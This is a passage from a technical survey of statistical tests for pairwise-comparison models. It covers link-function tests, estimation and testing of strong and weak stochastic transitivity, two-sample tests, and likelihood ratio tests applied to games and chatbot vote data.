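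The first term of the cutoff does not depend on k, so later rounds cannot make up for poorly estimated scores. In a complete schedule, √m is about n, and the first two terms are similar when k₁ and k are similar, so Makur and Singh suggest splitting the data equally between fitting and testing. In a single cycle of 100 items, √m is only about 14, compared with n = 100, so the analyst should use more of the data to fit the scores.

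Ending the test without a rejection does not justify accepting the null hypothesis, although Makur and Singh write that the analyst can do so. Their bound on the type II error covers only separations above a constant multiple of √(t/(nk₁)), and smaller violations may remain undetected however long the test runs.

### Rejecting one link function and not another

Each run tests a single link function. Rejecting the logistic curve means that no scores fit the data through that curve, but another increasing curve might still fit. This result does not rule out SST either, because models with other increasing curves also satisfy SST.

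For example, suppose that a tenth of voters click at random and the rest follow Bradley–Terry. The link function is then F(t) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(t), where σ is the logistic curve. If the scores of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.907, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.948. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require the third to be 0.990. With enough data, a test will reject the logistic curve, although the items have scores and a clear ranking.

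An analyst could use this F in Makur and Singh's test, but the test's guarantees would not apply here. They hold only if the logarithm of F is strictly concave over the whole range of score differences. The logistic and Gaussian curves meet this condition, but this F fails it once differences exceed about 1.5.

Rejecting the logistic model but not the Gaussian, or the reverse, is weak evidence that one fits better, because the two models make nearly the same predictions. If the Gaussian model were true in the running example, a test of the loop sum would need about 17,000 comparisons per pair to reject Bradley–Terry with 80 percent power.

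With ordinary amounts of data, the test will usually reject both curves or neither. When it rejects only one, that is mostly because T was close to the cutoff. Makur and Singh applied the test with both curves to the 12 NBA teams that had played the most games since 2002. Both models were consistent with the data over short periods, but the test increasingly rejected both as they added seasons. Chatbot votes showed a similar pattern, with both models fitting small groups of chatbots better than large ones. Comparing the curves' predictions for held-out comparisons is a better way to choose between them than checking which one a test rejects.

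Other link functions can differ more. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) shows theoretically that the accuracy of the estimated scores can differ significantly between two Thurstone choice models, whereas a 1992 paper by Stern, which it cites, suggested that the exact choice of model matters little in applications. Differences between link functions are easiest to see in one-sided contests, as in the example with random clicks, because the curves diverge most in their tails.

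If a test rejects the logistic, the Gaussian and a few other link functions, some other increasing function may still fit. To rule out every increasing link function, the analyst must show that the data violate a condition they all imply, such as SST or the quadruple condition.

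## Testing strong stochastic transitivity without a parametric model

When SST is the null hypothesis, the analyst looks for the table closest to the data among all tables that respect some order of the items, without fitting scores or choosing a curve.

### Tables that become monotone after sorting

In Shah and colleagues' description, a win-probability matrix satisfies SST if its rows and columns can be put in the same item order so that the probabilities never fall from left to right along a row or rise from top to bottom down a column. This agrees with the condition on triples except when some contests are exactly even.

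If the order is known, SST is a list of linear inequalities between entries, and finding the table closest to the data is a convex problem that standard software can solve. But the order is usually unknown. Each of the n! possible orders gives a different convex set, and the union of these sets is not convex. For example, suppose three tables have the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the higher-ranked item always wins. Each table satisfies SST, but their average violates it because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

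The closest SST table can rank the items in a different order from the one implied by the pairwise favourites. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.80 and B beats C with probability 0.667. If p_AC is 0.55, SST fails. Keeping the order A, B, C means moving both p_AB and p_AC to 0.675, a total squared change of 0.031. Placing C above B only requires lowering p_BC to just under one half, a squared change of 0.028. An exhaustive search must therefore try every order. Seven items have 5,040 orders, ten have 3.6 million, and 20 have more than 10^18.

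### How accurately the data determine the table

Shah and colleagues ask how well anyone can estimate an SST table from one comparison per pair. They measure the error by the average squared difference per entry, in the worst case over all SST tables. For the best possible estimator, this error lies between constant multiples of

1/n and (log n)²/n.

Least squares over all SST tables achieves the upper bound, and the probability of a larger error falls exponentially with n. For Bradley–Terry and similar score models, the best rate is 1/n. Dropping the scores and the link function therefore worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor, even though some SST tables are far from every score model.

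The lower bound comes from a simple family of tables. Suppose the order is known and every item always beats the items two or more places below it. The n − 1 probabilities between neighbours can then take any values between one half and 1. The analyst sees one game for each pair of neighbours, so the total squared error is at least of order n. Dividing by the n² entries gives a lower bound of order 1/n.

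The upper bound holds because nearby entries in a monotone table constrain one another, so the number of noticeably different monotone tables grows slowly. The unknown order multiplies this number by n!, but the logarithm of n! is less than n log n. For 100 items, this logarithm is about 364, while an unrestricted table has 4,950 free probabilities.

Under MST or WST, the error stays above a fixed constant however many items there are. Suppose the items split into a strong half and a weak half, with even contests within each half. The probability that a strong item beats a weak one can then take any value above one half, separately for each pair, without violating MST. About half of all the probabilities can therefore vary independently, and each must be estimated from a single game. Reducing the error would require repeated comparisons of the same pairs, since results for other pairs would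 not help.

A score model is not a safe substitute for an SST fit. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, the higher-ranked item won each contest with probability 0.9, which satisfies SST, but the error of a fitted Thurstone model did not shrink as they added items.

### What fast algorithms achieve

Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute the least-squares fit in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of n. They therefore analyse a faster method, singular value thresholding, which splits the table of results into patterns of different strengths, removes the weak ones as noise and rebuilds the table from the rest.

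This works because a few row patterns can approximate an SST table well. Of any two rows, one is at least as large as the other in every entry, so two rows with similar totals must be similar throughout. Sorting the rows into s groups by their totals and replacing every row in a group with one representative gives an average squared error of at most 1/s. Estimating s patterns from noisy data adds an error of order s/n. Choosing s ≈ √n balances the two errors and gives a total error of order 1/√n. Shah and colleagues prove that thresholding cannot do better in the worst case.

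One algorithm reaches the optimal rate, up to logarithms, for tables in which every favourite wins with probability at least ½ + γ, for some fixed γ > 0. It first finds the order that disagrees with the fewest results, then fits a monotone table in that order. Its running time is polynomial in n, but the power is so high that the algorithm could not be included in the simulations.

Minimizing disagreements fails when some contests are even. Suppose that the first third of the items always beat the last third, the middle third beat the last third with probability 0.75, and all other contests are even. Swapping the first and middle thirds does not change the expected number of disagreements, so the method does not identify the stronger third, even though the first third beats the last third more often than the middle third does.

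Later algorithms narrowed the gap. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier*, reached a rate of 1/n^(3/4), and Liu and Moitra (2020) reached about 1/n^(5/6). Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, removed Liu and Moitra's requirement for a slowly growing number of comparisons per pair and extended the result to data with missing pairs. They attribute the improvement over 1/n^(3/4) to using information shared among many items, whereas Mao and colleagues compare items only two at a time.

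Pilliat and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly refines a partial ranking. When the order within a group of items is unclear, it uses the items already ranked above and below the group to bound the group's win probabilities. If the bounds against some opponent nearly coincide, that opponent cannot help order the group, so the algorithm ignores it. A spectral method then combines the results against the remaining opponents.

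This algorithm relies on the order of the rows and allows the columns to be in any order. Its ranking error is optimal up to logarithmic factors for that wider class of tables, so an algorithm with a faster rate for SST must also use the order of the columns. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, still give 1/n^(5/6) as the best rate of any known polynomial-time algorithm for SST. For a closely related model with separate orders for rows and columns, they describe whether a fast optimal algorithm exists as an important open problem.

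### A test derived from estimation

These results concern estimation. Toyoda, writing in September 2026, still lists tests for verifying SST as future work. But an accurate fit leads directly to a test whose null hypothesis is SST, using the same sample splitting as the test for generalized Thurstone models:

1. Divide the comparisons of each pair into two parts.
2. Fit an SST table M to the first part by least squares.
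3. On the second part, compute the unbiased estimate of (p_ij − M_ij)² for every ordered pair, add these estimates and divide by n².
4. Reject SST if the result exceeds a cutoff.

Let r bound the average squared error of the fit. If P satisfies SST, the true average squared distance between P and M is at most r, with high probability. If P is at separation ε from SST, this distance is at least ε², however poor the fit, because M is an SST table. The random error from the second part is smaller than r when r is of order (log n)²/n. A cutoff of 2r therefore separates the two cases once ε² exceeds a constant multiple of r. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the test detects squared average deviations above order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

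Three comparisons per pair are enough, with one used for the fit and two for the distance estimate. One comparison per pair is too few for any test. The earlier example of a table with random probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 shows that this limit also applies to SST, because about a quarter of the table's triples form cycles, which violate SST.

The argument under the alternative fails if the fitted table violates SST. Singular value thresholding may return such a table, which could closely match a cyclic table and cause the test to miss the violation. Shah and colleagues mention another fast estimator with similar accuracy that always returns an SST table. An analyst who has estimated an order can also fit the best monotone table in that order.

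The accuracy of the fit then determines the smallest detectable deviation. The table sets all constants and logarithmic factors to 1 and assumes a fixed number of comparisons per pair, so it shows only how the methods scale.

| Fit | Squared error per entry | Detectable deviation, n = 100 | Detectable deviation, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast estimator of Shah and colleagues | 1/√n | 0.32 | 0.10 |
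| Mao and colleagues | 1/n^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pilliat and colleagues | 1/n^(5/6) | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Least squares over all orders | 1/n | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The logarithmic factors matter for realistic numbers of items. For 100 items, (log n)²/n is 0.21, barely below 0.25, the largest squared error from guessing one half for every entry. An analyst would therefore have to find the cutoff by simulation. This is harder than for Bradley–Terry because the fitting error can vary greatly within the null. The fit is exact when the higher-ranked item always wins, since the data then contain no noise, but it has much more error when most contests are close. A cutoff simulated from one SST table may therefore be wrong for another.

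For MST and WST, this approach needs many comparisons of every pair because the fitting error does not shrink as the number of items grows.

### Whether a test can do better than estimation

A test does not have to estimate the whole table, so it might detect deviations smaller than the fitting error. But when each pair has only a few comparisons, the improvement is at most logarithmic. The triangle construction that Makur and Singh use for Thurstone models also gives a lower bound for SST.

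The lower bound starts from a table of even contests, which satisfies SST, and divides it into triangles. Each triangle is then made a weak cycle, in which each item beats the next with probability ½ + η. An SST table cannot contain a cycle, so it must differ from the altered table by at least η on one pair in every triangle. With about n²/6 triangles, the separation from SST is at least about 0.58η. By Makur and Singh's theorem, no test can reliably distinguish these tables from the even one when η² is below a constant multiple of 1/(nk), where k is the number of comparisons per pair. The critical threshold for SST is therefore at least of order 1/√(nk), the same order as for Bradley–Terry.

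For a fixed number k of comparisons per pair, the lower bound for testing matches the test derived from estimation, up to logarithms, but the gap widens as k grows. Applying Shah and colleagues' argument to averages of k comparisons gives an upper bound of order 1/(n√k) on the squared fitting error, up to logarithms, while the lower bound for testing is 1/(nk). With 100 times as many comparisons per pair, the first bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

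No estimator can avoid this slower improvement, at least for k up to about n². Suppose the probabilities in an SST table change gradually, and the table is divided into blocks of m × m entries. If neighbouring blocks differ by about m/n, the probabilities in each block can be raised or lowered by a fraction of that amount without violating SST. The km² games in a block determine its average to within about 1/(m√k). When m is about √n/k^(1/4), this uncertainty is as large as the possible shift, so one cannot tell from the data whether each block was raised or lowered. The resulting squared error is about (m/n)², or 1/(n√k).

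It remains open whether a test can avoid this limit when there are many comparisons per pair. In the block example, every possible table satisfies SST, so testing SST does not require identifying the true table. Uncertainty about which table is true still limits the split test because it measures the distance to one fitted table.

### Testing whether two data sets share a table

Rastogi and colleagues test a different null hypothesis, that two data sets come from the same win-probability matrix. Call the two matrices P and Q. Suppose that each ordered pair has k comparisons in each data set, and that i beats j in X of them in the first and Y in the second. The pair contributes

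( X(X − 1) + Y(Y − 1) ) / (2(k − 1)) − XY/k

to the statistic. On average, this equals (k/2)(p_ij − q_ij)², so the sum T has mean zero when the matrices are equal. The general formula allows different numbers of comparisons in the two data sets and omits pairs with fewer than two comparisons in either.

For n items, the basic version of the test rejects when T is at least 11n. Rastogi and colleagues prove that its two error rates sum to at most one third if k is at least 2 and ε² exceeds a constant multiple of 1/(nk), where ε is the distance between the two matrices, measured in the same way as the separation.

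The cutoff is very conservative. With 20 evenly matched items and ten comparisons per ordered pair in each data set, T exceeds about 12 by chance in 5 percent of cases, but the cutoff is 220. The average value of T reaches 12 when ε is about 0.08, but reaches 220 only when ε is 0.33. Rastogi and colleagues therefore also give a permutation version, which they use in their experiments. It pools each pair's comparisons from both data sets, randomly reassigns them to the two sets and recomputes T. Repeating this many times gives a cutoff suited to the data.

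They then ask whether knowing that both matrices satisfy some model makes the problem easier.

| Assumption about both matrices | Their test detects ε² above order | No test is reliable for ε² below order |
|---|---|---|
| None (k at least 2) | 1/(nk) | 1/(nk) |
| WST or MST | 1/(nk) | 1/(nk) |
| SST | 1/(nk) | 1/(n^(3/2) k) |
| Bradley–Terry or another score model | 1/(nk) | 1/(n^(3/2) k) |

Assuming MST or WST does not improve the rate. The hardest example is the matched-pairs construction from the spectral test, modified so that the item from the top half is always the favourite. The modified matrix satisfies MST for an order that puts the top half first.

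For SST and score models, the published upper and lower bounds on ε do not match. With constants set to 1, they are about 0.03 and 0.01 for 100 items and ten comparisons per pair. In Rastogi and colleagues' simulations with 20 items, their test had the same power for Bradley–Terry, SST and unrestricted matrices. This shows that the extra structure does not increase the power of their test, but it might increase the power of a test based on another statistic.

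For Bradley–Terry with scores in a limited range, a better statistic compares each item's total wins in the two data sets. Suppose all contests among 100 items are known to be even in the first population. In the second, 50 strong items beat the other 50 with probability 0.55, and each pair plays twice. The squared deviations, each divided by its variance, add up to about 50 more than expected if the populations were the same, whether the sum is over items or over pairs. But the chance variation in the sum is about 14 for the 100 totals and about 70 for the 4,950 pairs, so the difference is easier to detect from the totals. More generally, comparing totals reaches the lower bound of order 1/(n^(3/2) k), because every change in the scores shifts the totals.

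Total wins are not enough under SST, because adding a weak cycle to the probabilities in a table with clear favourites can leave every item's expected total unchanged without violating SST. The gap for SST therefore remains open.

### How equality differs from fit

A two-sample test cannot show whether the data satisfy SST, because its null hypothesis is only that the two data sets come from the same matrix. That hypothesis is true if both come from the same strongly cyclic matrix, which violates SST, and false if they come from two different Bradley–Terry matrices, even though each satisfies SST. In their analysis, Rastogi and colleagues assume that both matrices satisfy SST under the null and the alternative. In a test of fit, SST is the null, and the alternative contains matrices that violate it.

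The two-sample test can instead check whether data sets can reasonably be combined before testing fit. Rastogi and colleagues applied it to teams in four European football leagues, with 801 decisive games from the 2016–17 season and 788 from 2017–18. They found no significant change between seasons (p = 0.971). This is weak evidence that the teams' strengths stayed the same, because two teams meet only twice a season and the statistic omits any pair that did not play two decisive games in each season.

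They also compared two ways of collecting judgments from online workers. One group compared items directly, and another rated items, which the researchers then converted into comparisons. For 2,017 direct and 1,671 converted comparisons on 74 items, the test rejected equality (p = 0.003). The two methods therefore seem to produce different probabilities, and pooling their data could distort the results of a test of fit. However, the p-value may be too small because the permutation treats judgments as independent, even though each worker supplied several. When analyzing people's rankings of sushi types, Rastogi and colleagues avoided this problem by reassigning each person's whole ranking.

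### Computational barriers

Some evidence, much of it based on the planted clique problem, suggests that fast tests cannot always match the best possible test. The problem is to detect a group of vertices that are all joined to one another in a random graph on n vertices, where every other pair is joined with probability one half. With unlimited computing time, one can detect the group once its size is a large enough multiple of log n. The known fast algorithms need a size of order √n, and under the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better.

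Rastogi and colleagues translate this problem into SST matrices. If the conjecture is true and each pair has one comparison in each data set, no polynomial-time two-sample test is reliable for ε² below order 1/(n (log log n)²). They point out that this limit nearly matches the rate of their own test. The match is not exact because their test needs at least two comparisons per pair, so it cannot run on the single-comparison data that the limit applies to.

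Carpentier and Verzelen describe a similar gap for a table of experts' answers to questions, in which only the experts have an order. The null hypothesis is that every expert guesses at random. For n experts and n questions, the best possible test detects squared average deviations of order 1/n^(5/4), up to logarithms. Tests based on low-degree polynomials, which researchers often use as a proxy for all fast algorithms, need deviations of order 1/n. For estimation, *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) also cites a result that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, fast algorithms cannot fully exploit simpler structure in an SST table. That result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with the optimal worst-case rate of 1/n.

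None of these barriers applies directly to testing SST as a null hypothesis. Rastogi and colleagues' barrier concerns distinguishing an even table from one with a hidden block of uneven contests, but both tables satisfy SST, so a test of fit should accept both. A barrier for testing SST would have to involve violations, such as cycles, that slower algorithms can detect but fast ones cannot. A polynomial-time test of SST might therefore detect squared deviations of order 1/n, even if no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the table that accurately.

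## Tests that can confirm weak transitivity

The tests of fit in the previous sections take a model or a form of transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not confirm transitivity. Tests that can confirm WST, the condition that the favourites form a ranking, instead take the failure of WST as the null hypothesis.

### Why transitivity is usually the null hypothesis

Most researchers who test transitivity want to find violations. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that any claim of individuals violating transitivity requires "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". Taking transitivity as the null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on that claim. Toyoda cites a 1985 likelihood ratio test of this kind, and studies of honey bees and gray jays that used binomial tests.

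Treating a non-rejection as support for transitivity can be a mistake. A second paper by the same three psychologists, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), criticizes studies that reject transitivity only if intransitive answers are more common than random answering would produce. With five options, a person can answer the ten pairwise questions in 1,024 ways, of which 904 are intransitive. A group that answered at random would therefore pass as transitive, even though 88 percent of its members gave intransitive answers.

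Evidence for WST matters when a ranking method relies on WST. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, point out that a sorting-based algorithm returns a complete ranking even when the pairwise favourites form cycles. The ranking then depends on the order in which the algorithm compared the items.

### Toyoda's test

Toyoda's null hypothesis is that at least one triple of items violates WST. This includes triples in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A and C are exactly even. Such a triple violates WST because C is even with A and A usually beats B, so C should beat B at least half the time, but C usually loses to B.

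Suppose every pair has been compared k times. The test has four steps:

1. For each triple, take the win rates around the loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a cycle, these are all at least one half or all at most one half.
2. For each rate p̂, compute 2k[p̂ log(2p̂) + (1 − p̂) log(2(1 − p̂))], which measures how far the results are from an even contest. Add the values for the rates below one half, and separately those for the rates above one half. The smaller sum is the triple's distance from the nearest cycle.
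3. Let T be the smallest distance among all triples.
4. Reject the null, and so confirm WST, if T exceeds 4.23. This is the cutoff at the 5 percent level. The cutoffs at the 10 and 1 percent levels are 2.95 and 7.29.

For example, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 times in 100. The win rates around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the rate of C over A to one half would produce a cycle, at a distance of 4.03. Producing the opposite cycle would require lowering the other two rates to one half, at a distance of 8.05. T is therefore 4.03, with a p-value of 0.056, and the test does not confirm WST. With 110 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, T is 4.43, the p-value is 0.045, and the test confirms WST.

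These figures are for observed win rates of exactly 60 percent. If 60 percent is instead the true probability, the observed rates vary, and the test confirms WST with 110 comparisons per pair a little less than half the time. It needs about 215 comparisons per pair for 80 percent power. It can never confirm WST with three or fewer, because T is at most 4.16 even if the favourite always wins.

For three items, Toyoda's calculation is the same as that of the Gail–Simon test, which medical statisticians have used since 1985 to check whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) explains that the test's null hypothesis is that the effects in all groups have the same sign. Likewise, three items form a cycle when the three advantages around the loop have the same sign. The formulas in *The FREQ Procedure*,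 a manual for the statistics program SAS, also take the smaller of two sums, and they give the same cutoff of 4.23 for three groups. Toyoda's main addition is to extend the test to any number of items.

### Why the cutoff does not depend on the number of items

Ten items form 120 triples, and 100 items form 161,700. The cutoff can stay the same for any number of triples, even though testing many hypotheses usually requires a stricter one, because the test confirms WST only if every triple is far from a cycle. If WST is false, at least one triple violates it. The test can make a type I error only if that triple's distance exceeds 4.23 by chance, which has a probability of at most about 5 percent. The other triples can only make T smaller, which makes an error less likely.

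The worst case for a triple occurs when A and B are even, B and C are even, and C always beats A. This violates WST, but chance results in the even contests can make it look like a ranking. Each even contest adds nothing to the distance half the time, and otherwise adds approximately the square of a standard normal variable. For large k, the probability of exceeding a cutoff c is therefore

½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c),

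where χ²₁ and χ²₂ have chi-square distributions with one and two degrees of freedom. This equals 5 percent at c = 4.23. Toyoda proves that more items do not change the worst case. If A, B and C always beat every additional item, and the additional items have a strict order among themselves, the triples that include them are so far from a cycle that they never determine T.

The test is very conservative in less extreme cases. When Toyoda simulated a clear cycle with win probabilities of 0.6, the test never confirmed WST in 2,000 data sets.

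### The signal needed for high power

The number of items affects the power of the test because every triple must pass. Let Δ be the smallest number such that changing each probability by at most Δ could make WST fail. Toyoda proves that the type II error tends to zero if kΔ²/log n grows without limit, where n is the number of items. It is not known whether a weaker signal would be enough.

If the stronger item in each pair wins 60 percent of the time, Δ is 0.1. The table gives the requirements for this case, calculated from the normal approximation.

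| Items | Comparisons per pair for 80% power | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 215 | 645 |
| 10 | 510 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 870 | 4.3 million |

As the number of items increases, the number of comparisons per pair grows slowly, but the total grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Lowering the win rate from 60 to 55 percent, which halves the advantage over chance, would make every figure about four times as large.

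An exact tie between neighbours in the ranking does not lower T. If A and B split 110 games evenly and each beats C 66 times in 110, T is still 4.43, because a ranking exists whichever of A and B is stronger. But if three items are all exactly evenly matched, Δ is zero. WST holds, but an arbitrarily small change could turn the three into a cycle, so the test cannot reach high power with any number of comparisons.

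### A sequential test that can choose the pairs

Haddenhorst and colleagues study tests for comparisons that arrive one at a time. A test can passively monitor an algorithm that is ranking the items, or it can choose which pair to compare next. Their procedures control the probabilities of wrongly confirming WST and of wrongly rejecting it, so either hypothesis can serve as the null.

The procedures run a separate binomial test for each pair. In the main version, the test picks a favourite as soon as one item leads the other by enough wins. The required lead depends on a margin h, where no true probability is assumed to lie within h of one half. It also depends on the error rate allowed for each pair, which is the overall rate divided by roughly the number of pairs. Once every pair has a favourite, the procedure confirms WST if the favourites form a ranking.

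A simpler version compares each pair a fixed number of times. For ten items, a margin h of 0.04 and error rates of 5 percent, it needs 2,126 comparisons per pair, or 95,670 in total. The total grows in proportion to n² log(n)/h². Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that every valid procedure needs an expected total of at least order n²/h² in the worst case, so their procedure is optimal up to a factor of log n.

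Their improved version stops before every pair has a favourite. If A beats both B and C, the three items have a ranking whichever of B and C is stronger. The procedure therefore skips a pair once every other item is known either to beat both of its members or to lose to both. With n items, at most n/2 pairs, rounded down, can remain undecided, not (n + 1)/3, rounded down, as Haddenhorst and colleagues state. If A and B both beat C and D, for example, the pairs A–B and C–D can both remain undecided, but the published formula allows only one undecided pair among four items. Confirming WST for ten items still requires a favourite in at least 40 of the 45 pairs, so data that lack comparisons for many pairs cannot confirm it.

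This shortcut saves much more when WST is false, because a single cycle is enough to refute it. In one experiment with six items, where the favourite in each pair won 60 percent of the time, the basic procedure needed 25,919 comparisons on average to confirm WST, and the improved one needed 25,639. When the favourites formed nine cycles, the basic procedure needed about as many comparisons as before, but the improved one needed fewer than 10,000.

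The procedure uses a stricter error rate for each pair than it needs to confirm WST. If WST is false and no pair is exactly even, some three items form a cycle, and the procedure can wrongly confirm WST only if it picks the wrong favourite in at least one of those three pairs. Allowing each pair one third of the overall error rate would therefore keep the chance of a false confirmation within the overall rate, however many items there are. Refuting WST still requires a stricter rate, because there are many pairs and a mistake in any of them could create a false cycle.

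### What the lower bounds imply for SST

Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that testing for MST or SST requires an infinite expected number of comparisons in the worst case, even when the margin h is known. Their theorem applies to procedures that always stop eventually and keep both error rates below fixed levels for every matrix with that margin. For SST, the expected number is infinite whenever the true matrix satisfies SST but an arbitrarily small change would violate it.

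The 60 percent example is such a matrix. SST requires A to beat C at least 60 percent of the time, which is exactly the true rate, so SST would fail if the rate were 59.99 percent. The procedure must give different answers in these two cases, and the closer the two rates are, the more comparisons it needs. WST is much easier to confirm here because it requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

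WST has the same difficulty when contests are exactly even, but the margin h excludes those cases. The margin does not exclude the corresponding cases for SST, in which two probabilities equal each other but not one half.

The theorem does not make SST untestable. It does not imply that matrices satisfying SST by a margin require an infinite sample. It also does not apply to tests that only have to detect violations above a given separation, such as those in the previous section, or to fixed-sample tests that control only one type of error.

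By the same argument, a test that confirms SST could use one cutoff for any number of items, because SST is also a condition on triples. For three items, an analyst could check that A's win rate against C is significantly higher than both A's rate against B and B's rate against C, and that both of those lower rates are significantly above one half. If the true rates are 0.889, 0.80 and 0.667, as in the Bradley–Terry example, the test would need about 200 comparisons per pair for 80 percent power.

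### Simulations comparing the two tests

Toyoda compared the likelihood ratio test with the improved sequential procedure, using 3, 10 or 15 items, 100 to 900 comparisons per pair and an assumed margin of 0.04. In the likelihood ratio test's worst case, where two pairs are exactly even, its type I error stayed close to 5 percent. The sequential procedure's error rose with the number of comparisons to far above 5 percent.

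This happens because the procedure eventually picks a favourite by chance in each evenly matched pair. Since C always beats A, only one of the four possible outcomes, A over B and B over C, forms a cycle. The procedure confirms WST in the other three, so its error rate would approach 75 percent as the number of comparisons grows.

The even pairs violate the procedure's assumption about the margin, so the result does not contradict its guarantee. Haddenhorst and colleagues also give a version that assumes no margin and requires a larger lead as the number of comparisons grows. It would rarely pick a favourite in an even pair, but might never stop. Toyoda's simulations did not include this version.

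In simulations where weak stochastic transitivity held, the sequential procedure generally had higher power when the favourite won 55 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio test reached high power sooner at 65 percent, especially with 15 items.

The leads that the two tests require explain this pattern. The likelihood ratio test needs a lead of about 2.06√k wins in the decisive pair after k comparisons, or 21 wins after 100 comparisons and 62 after 900. With these settings, the sequential procedure needs a lead of 24 for three items and 49 for 15, however many comparisons it takes. Strong favourites quickly reach the smaller lead that the likelihood ratio test requires early on, while weak favourites are easier to confirm with the sequential procedure because its required lead does not grow. But the fixed lead is only valid if the assumed margin is correct, so an analyst who cannot rule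 out even contests should use the likelihood ratio test.

### What a confirmation justifies

If comparisons are independent and the probabilities stay constant, confirming WST is evidence that the items have a ranking, possibly with ties. The observed order may still be wrong, because the test can confirm WST even when two neighbouring items are too close to tell which ranks higher.

WST also does not guarantee an efficient way to find the best item. In *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018) prove that finding the best of n items under WST alone takes at least on the order of n² comparisons, even if the algorithm chooses the pairs. Under MST, their algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to n.

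An approximate ranking can require far fewer comparisons than confirming WST. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the order that agrees with as many results as possible. They assume a version of WST without ties and need no score model. If pairs are chosen at random, the share of pairs in the wrong order becomes small once the total number of comparisons is well above n log(n)/q², where q is the smallest gap between two items' chances of winning when they are compared. For 100 items and 60/40 contests, this expression is about 11,500, while confirming WST takes 4.3 million comparisons. The 11,500 omits an unknown constant, but the difference is very large. Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so Zhang and Chen use an approximate algorithm.

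Confirming WST does not support Bradley–Terry or any other score model. For example, if all three pairs split 60/40, Toyoda's test confirms WST from 110 comparisons per pair, and the chi-square test starts to reject Bradley–Terry at about 300.

The Bradley–Terry ranking can be wrong even when WST holds. Suppose that each pair plays 500 games, A beats both B and C in 55 percent of them, and B beats C in 95 percent. T is 5.0, so the test confirms WST, and the only ranking that agrees with all three favourites puts A first. But Bradley–Terry puts B first, because B has 700 wins and A has 550. This example shows that WST alone does not guarantee that a Bradley–Terry fit finds an optimal ranking, but Rajkumar and Agarwal prove in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* that a condition weaker than the model itself is sufficient.

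When the data pool many people's judgments, confirming WST does not show that each person has transitive preferences. Suppose that 60 percent of people rank A over B over C, while the other 40 percent prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the pooled data, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 60 percent of the time. WST therefore holds, even though 40 percent of the people have cyclic preferences.

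## Likelihood ratio tests on seven games and a chatbot leaderboard

Game servers and chatbot leaderboards store millions of results, but most pairs of players on a large server never play each other. This makes the classical likelihood ratio test, which gives every pair its own win probability, unreliable. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) instead test Bradley–Terry against a model with only two extra parameters. They use half of the games to learn what kind of departure from Bradley–Terry to look for, and the other half to test for it.

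### Learning a departure from half of the games

The test has five steps:

1. For each game, swap the order of the two players with probability one half and reverse the recorded result to match. This removes any first-move advantage.
2. Divide the games at random into a training half and a test half.
3. From the training half, compute two numbers g₁ and g₂ for each ordered pair of players. These are the features.
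4. On the test half, fit Bradley–Terry, and then fit the larger model in which the log-odds that i beats j are w_i − w_j + c₁g₁ + c₂g₂.
5. Reject Bradley–Terry if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds a cutoff.

If Bradley–Terry is true, the scores alone give the correct probability for every test game. The features come from other games, so they can only fit noise, and the true values of c₁ and c₂ are zero. The statistic then has approximately a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, however many pairs there are. If Bradley–Terry is false, the features help only when they capture some of the departure from the model, so a failure to reject it may only mean that the features were badly chosen.

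Tang and colleagues use two kinds of features. The score features are the two players' own scores, ŵ_i and ŵ_j, estimated from the training half. These did not lead to a rejection for the chatbot votes or for Hearthstone, an online card game. For these data sets, Tang and colleagues fitted two numbers u and v for each item, with log-odds

u_i v_j − u_j v_i,

and used the products u_i v_j and u_j v_i as cyclic features. The idea comes from Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, and the formula is the one that produced rock–paper–scissors in Lee and Chen's model. Trying a second set of features after the first has failed gives the test two chances to reject, which an analyst can allow for by doubling the p-value.

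### What the features can detect

The score features, as described in the paper, cannot detect a violation. Their contribution to the log-odds is

c₁ŵ_i + c₂ŵ_j = ½(c₁ − c₂)(ŵ_i − ŵ_j) + ½(c₁ + c₂)(ŵ_i + ŵ_j).

The first term is a difference of scores, which Bradley–Terry can already reproduce by adjusting w, so only the sum ŵ_i + ŵ_j is new. This sum is the same whichever player comes first, so after the random swap it carries no information about who wins. The test should therefore reject no more than about 5 percent of the time, whether or not Bradley–Terry is true.

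The test's failure to reject Bradley–Terry on the chatbot votes is therefore not evidence that the model fits. Yet Tang and colleagues report rejections with the score features on other games. Some detail missing from the description would have to explain these rejections. For example, if the fitting stopped before the scores on the test half had fully converged, adding the scores from the training half would improve the fit even for data that truly follow Bradley–Terry.

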